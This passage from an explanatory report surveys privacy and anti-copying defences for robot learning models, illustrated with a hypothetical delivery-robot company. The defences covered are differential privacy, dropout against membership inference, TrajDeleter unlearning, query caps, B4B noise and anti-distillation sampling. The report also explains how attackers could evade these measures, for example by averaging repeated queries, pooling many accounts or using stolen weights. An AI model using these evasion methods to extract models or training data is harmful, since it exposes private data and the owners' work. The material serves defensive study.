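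PriMORL did much worse on HalfCheetah, which has a 17-number state and came with only 2,003 trajectories. It scored 3,697, compared with 10,931 for MOPO, with $z = 0.001$, hundreds of times less noise than in the Cartpole tests. Rio and colleagues could not reach a reasonable $\epsilon$, and they blame both the larger state and the small dataset. A company with a fleet could fix the shortage of data. With ten times as many trajectories, it can use each one a tenth as often, keep the noise the same, and train for roughly ten times as many steps at the same $\epsilon$. It is unknown whether this would be enough for a model that predicts camera images.

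### Synthetic trips

A company can also train a differentially private generator and share or train on its output instead of the real recordings. Gong, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on public recordings from related tasks, then fine-tuned it on the sensitive ones with DP-SGD. They have two versions, which protect either single transitions or whole trajectories.

Policies trained on the synthetic data were tested in three simulated mazes. Policies trained on the real data had an average score of 79.

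| Protected record | $\epsilon$ = 1 | $\epsilon$ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One transition | 52 | 69 |
| One trajectory | 30 | 42 |

At the same $\epsilon$, protecting trajectories, the more useful unit, lowers performance more than protecting individual transitions. In a simulated kitchen task, the average score fell from about 23 with real data to 13 with protected transitions and 7 with protected trajectories, both at $\epsilon = 10$.

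The team also ran a white-box membership attack on the version that protects transitions. Without noise, the attack caught 86% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on the kitchen task and HalfCheetah, and between 9% and 13% in the mazes. At $\epsilon = 10$ it caught between 0.6% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. The formal limit at $\epsilon = 10$ allows nearly any attack success rate, so noise can defeat a real attack even when it is far too weak to give a meaningful guarantee. However, this attack tested single transitions, and someone with a whole trip could combine hundreds of weak scores.

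The maze results also show that this kind of privacy can leave information about the environment exposed. The mazes differ in layout and goal. With one of the learning algorithms, policies scored between 7 and 8 when trained on output from a generator that had used only the public mazes, and between 70 and 91 when trained on output from the generator after private fine-tuning. The synthetic recordings must therefore have carried information about the private maze. If Parcelwright gave a partner synthetic hospital trips, the partner might be unable to identify the real trips behind them and still learn how to get around the hospital.

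### Making actions less revealing

Parcelwright could change what the robot outputs without changing how the model is trained. Peng and colleagues tested five such defences against the action-error attack on OpenVLA, using the Spatial part of LIBERO. Without a defence, the attack had an AUC of at least 0.92 and the model had a success rate of about 70%.

Dropout gave the best trade-off. It switches off random units in the network, normally only during training. Leaving it on while the robot acts cut the AUC to 0.72 with a success rate of 67.2%. Random decoding, which samples each part of the action instead of always choosing the likeliest value, cut the AUC to 0.85 with a success rate of 72% to 74%. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them also reduced the leak, but task performance fell sharply, which makes sense because the arm needs the same precision that reveals its training data.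 Distorting the camera image hurt performance similarly and could make the arm fail almost completely.

The AUC of 0.72 may understate the leakage, because Peng and colleagues don't say whether it applies to single steps or whole trajectories. If it applies to single steps, and scores at different steps have a correlation of 0.1, averaging over 100 steps would bring the AUC back up to about 0.96. The attacker could also send the same image many times and average the returned actions. Twenty-five repeats would reduce independent random noise to a fifth, and the average action is what the attacker wants anyway. Peng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts in this way.

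### Deleting a trip after training

The hospital asked Parcelwright to stop using its data, but the policy had already learned from it. The obvious solution is to retrain the policy without the hospital's trips, which is expensive. A company can reduce the cost by training several models on separate parts of the data and retraining only the affected one, though each model then learns from less data.

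TrajDeleter, which Gong, Li and colleagues built for offline reinforcement learning, changes the existing policy instead. The first phase of training lowers the predicted reward of the policy's actions in states from the unwanted trajectories and raises it in states from the remaining trajectories. A second, shorter phase keeps the policy's predicted reward on the remaining trajectories close to the original policy's, so that performance doesn't collapse.

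The team tested it on three simulated robots with six learning algorithms, then used TrajAuditor to count how many deleted trajectories still seemed to influence the policy.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| More training on the remaining data | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% |

TrajDeleter took just over three minutes, while retraining took more than three hours. Its policies' rewards differed from those of retrained policies by 0.9% to 2.2% on average.

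Nearly all the failures came from one algorithm, PLAS-P. On Hopper and Walker2D, TrajAuditor still flagged between 40.5% and 60.7% of the deleted trajectories. It seems likely that the deletion failed, since TrajAuditor flagged at most 4.3% of the same trajectories after genuine retraining. Gong, Li and colleagues suggest that TrajAuditor may be the cause because it often misses real members for this algorithm, but missing members would make the flagged share too low.

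Successful deletions are hard to verify too. TrajAuditor misses about a fifth of the trajectories that a policy did train on, so even a method that did nothing would appear to have deleted some. It also measures influence by predicted reward, which TrajDeleter pushes down. A low score could mean that the policy has lost what it learned from a trajectory, or only that the predicted reward has fallen. In several cases TrajAuditor flagged fewer trajectories after TrajDeleter than after retraining, which suggests that the policy had become unusually bad in the states in the deleted trajectories. Someone who noticed a robot driving strangely only in hospital corridors might guess that data from hospitals had been deleted.

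Gong, Li and colleagues acknowledge that approximate deletion may not satisfy the law. TrajDeleter also requires a policy and predicted rewards, so it can't be applied to a world model without changes.

### Query limits

None of these methods stops anyone from copying a model. A copy of a differentially private model can work as well as the original, and it has the same privacy guarantee.

The simplest defence against extraction is a cap on queries, but the cap has to be very low to make extraction much harder. In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on ImageNet, and repeated the attack with 50,000. Halving the queries reduced the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 68.1% to 65.2%, and on two of the other three tasks the copy made with fewer queries did slightly better. A partner testing driving software in Parcelwright's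 simulator would reach a very low cap long before finishing legitimate tests.

A service can instead look for suspicious patterns in the requests it receives. Wang and colleagues, who built the RAPID defence for image services, describe detectors that score accounts by the number, timing and variety of their requests. They report that when a request looks like distillation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker can respond by slowing down, mixing in ordinary requests or spreading the work over many accounts. False alarms also leave honest users with worse answers.

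A privacy budget can also limit how many queries a model answers. *Privacy-Preserving Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Privacy-Aware Learners* (Gohari, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that adds noise to each answer and stops answering once it has used up a fixed budget. The design was meant to help a student policy learn, and students converged about four times faster than their teachers and often outperformed them. A budget that satisfies a privacy rule may therefore do little to prevent copying. The privacy guarantee also covers small differences between observations, not the presence of a training record, so it doesn't establish a limit on membership inference.

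### Noise that grows with coverage

B4B adds more noise as an account's queries cover more of the latent space, since thieves tend to cover more of it than customers do. The defence divides the space into 4,096 buckets and tracks the fraction $c$ that each account has reached. It then adds noise to the account's vectors with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda\Big(e^{\,\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,c/\beta} - 1\Big)$$

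With Dubiński and colleagues' settings ($\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$), the noise is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. Ordinary tasks stayed below 30% coverage after 50,000 queries. Noise of about 0.5 made the vectors useless for all four test tasks.

| User | CIFAR10 accuracy without B4B | With B4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest customer | 90.4% | 90.2% |
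| Thief, 50,000 queries | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Thief, 100,000 queries | 68.1% | 12.0% |

Honest users lost less than one percentage point on every task. Fixed noise, by contrast, either left both groups nearly unharmed or damaged both.

B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently to hinder thieves who open several accounts. The thief then has to send some of the same images from each account and fit a conversion between the accounts' vectors. When all the accounts sent ImageNet photographs, a copy made with two accounts of 50,000 queries each reached 39.6% accuracy, and one made with six accounts sharing about 100,000 queries reached 26.6%. A more careful thief could give each account one narrow subject and receive much cleaner vectors, although the shared images would still need enough variety to fit the conversion.

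B4B penalises users who make a broad range of queries, which isn't always a sign of theft. A partner with a legitimate reason to test software in all of Parcelwright's buildings could receive noisy vectors, while a competitor who wants an encoder only for hospital corridors would appear to be a legitimate customer.

### Anti-distillation sampling

Generators return images or text, so they need a different approach. The original anti-distillation sampling method (Savani et al., 2025) steers a language model towards words that make its answers less useful as training data. According to Diao and colleagues, changing the output distribution in this way can also lower quality for honest users.

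One proposed defence leaves the output distribution unchanged and controls the random seed behind each output. The service sorts requests into buckets by meaning and counts each account's requests in each bucket. The bucket and the count together determine the seed, so two accounts that each ask for a third clip of a lift opening get the same seed and therefore very similar clips. A single account always gets fresh seeds, so its owner notices nothing, but someone who pools the output of 50 accounts gets many near-duplicates.

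The table shows the accuracy of three student models before training on a teacher's answers, after ordinary training on them, and after training on answers from the defended service.

| Test and student | Before | Ordinary sampling | Defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
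| Coding (HumanEval), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence makes copying less efficient, but the students still kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement across all five combinations of test and student. In the image experiments, the effect depended on how completely accounts shared their random numbers. A standard measure of image error rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with full sharing, but only to 9.2 with partial sharing and imperfect buckets.

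Diao and colleagues point out that an attacker could send all similar requests through one account, or reword them so that they fall into different buckets. Organisations with a good reason to use many accounts would also get less varied results. The defence would do almost nothing for Parcelwright, since each partner has one account. Random numbers also have little effect when the next frame is easy to predict.

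Wang and colleagues' method, RAPID, alters the images a model generates. In their tests, earlier methods that calculate a separate alteration for each image took about two minutes per image, which would add about 90 minutes to a 45-frame rollout. RAPID builds the alteration into the decoder, so it adds no delay, and they report that it consistently made copied models worse. But a simulator's customers use its frames as test data, and an alteration that disrupts a copied model's training might also disrupt the driving software under test.

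### When the attacker has the weights

Query limits, B4B and anti-distillation sampling all run in the service around the model. Someone who downloads released weights, or copies them from a stolen robot, can run the model without that service, so there is no query cap, added noise or query log. They can also switch off dropout and random decoding. Wang and colleagues assume that the weights stay private, which is reasonable for an online image service but not for Parcelwright, whose robots operate in public with the policy's weights on board.

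Privacy protections applied during training still work after the model is stolen. Differential privacy's guarantee holds even when the attacker can see the finished model, and a model retrained from scratch without the hospital's trips has nothing from them to reveal. Neither method prevents a thief from using the stolen policy.

Parcelwright could also leave the decoder and reward head off each robot, because a policy like DreamerV3's uses the encoder and the recurrent summary to act but doesn't need the other two. Without the decoder, a thief would have no ready-made way to produce images, though someone with enough similar footage could train a replacement.

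The table sets out which defences apply to each secret and how well researchers have tested them.

| Secret | Attacker's access | Defence | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a trip was in the training data | Weights or outputs | Differential privacy for trajectories | Rio and colleagues: 78% to 98% of the non-private score at $\epsilon$ = 5.1 to 17 on three small tasks; no attack tested |
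| Whether a transition was in the training data | Weights of a synthetic-data generator | Differential privacy for transitions | Gong, Liu and colleagues: attack no better than guessing at $\epsilon$ = 10; maze score down from 79 to 69 |
| Whether a demonstration was in the training data | Actions for chosen images | Dropout or random decoding | Peng and colleagues: AUC down to 0.72 or 0.85 on one model; no adaptive attacker |
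| Influence of a trip after a deletion request | Weights or outputs | Retraining, or TrajDeleter | Gong, Li and colleagues: 90% to 99% of trips no longer flagged, by an imperfect auditor |
| A building's layout | Weights or outputs | Differential privacy for whole buildings | No published test on robot data, it seems |
| An encoder's behaviour | Latent vectors for chosen images | B4B | Dubiński and colleagues: copy's accuracy down from 68% to 12%; weaker against narrow queries |
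| A generator's behaviour | Outputs through many accounts | Anti-distillation sampling | Diao and colleagues: students kept 56% to 81% of their gain; no effect on a single account |
| Any model's behaviour | Weights | None of the query defences | They run outside the model, so a thief can leave them out |
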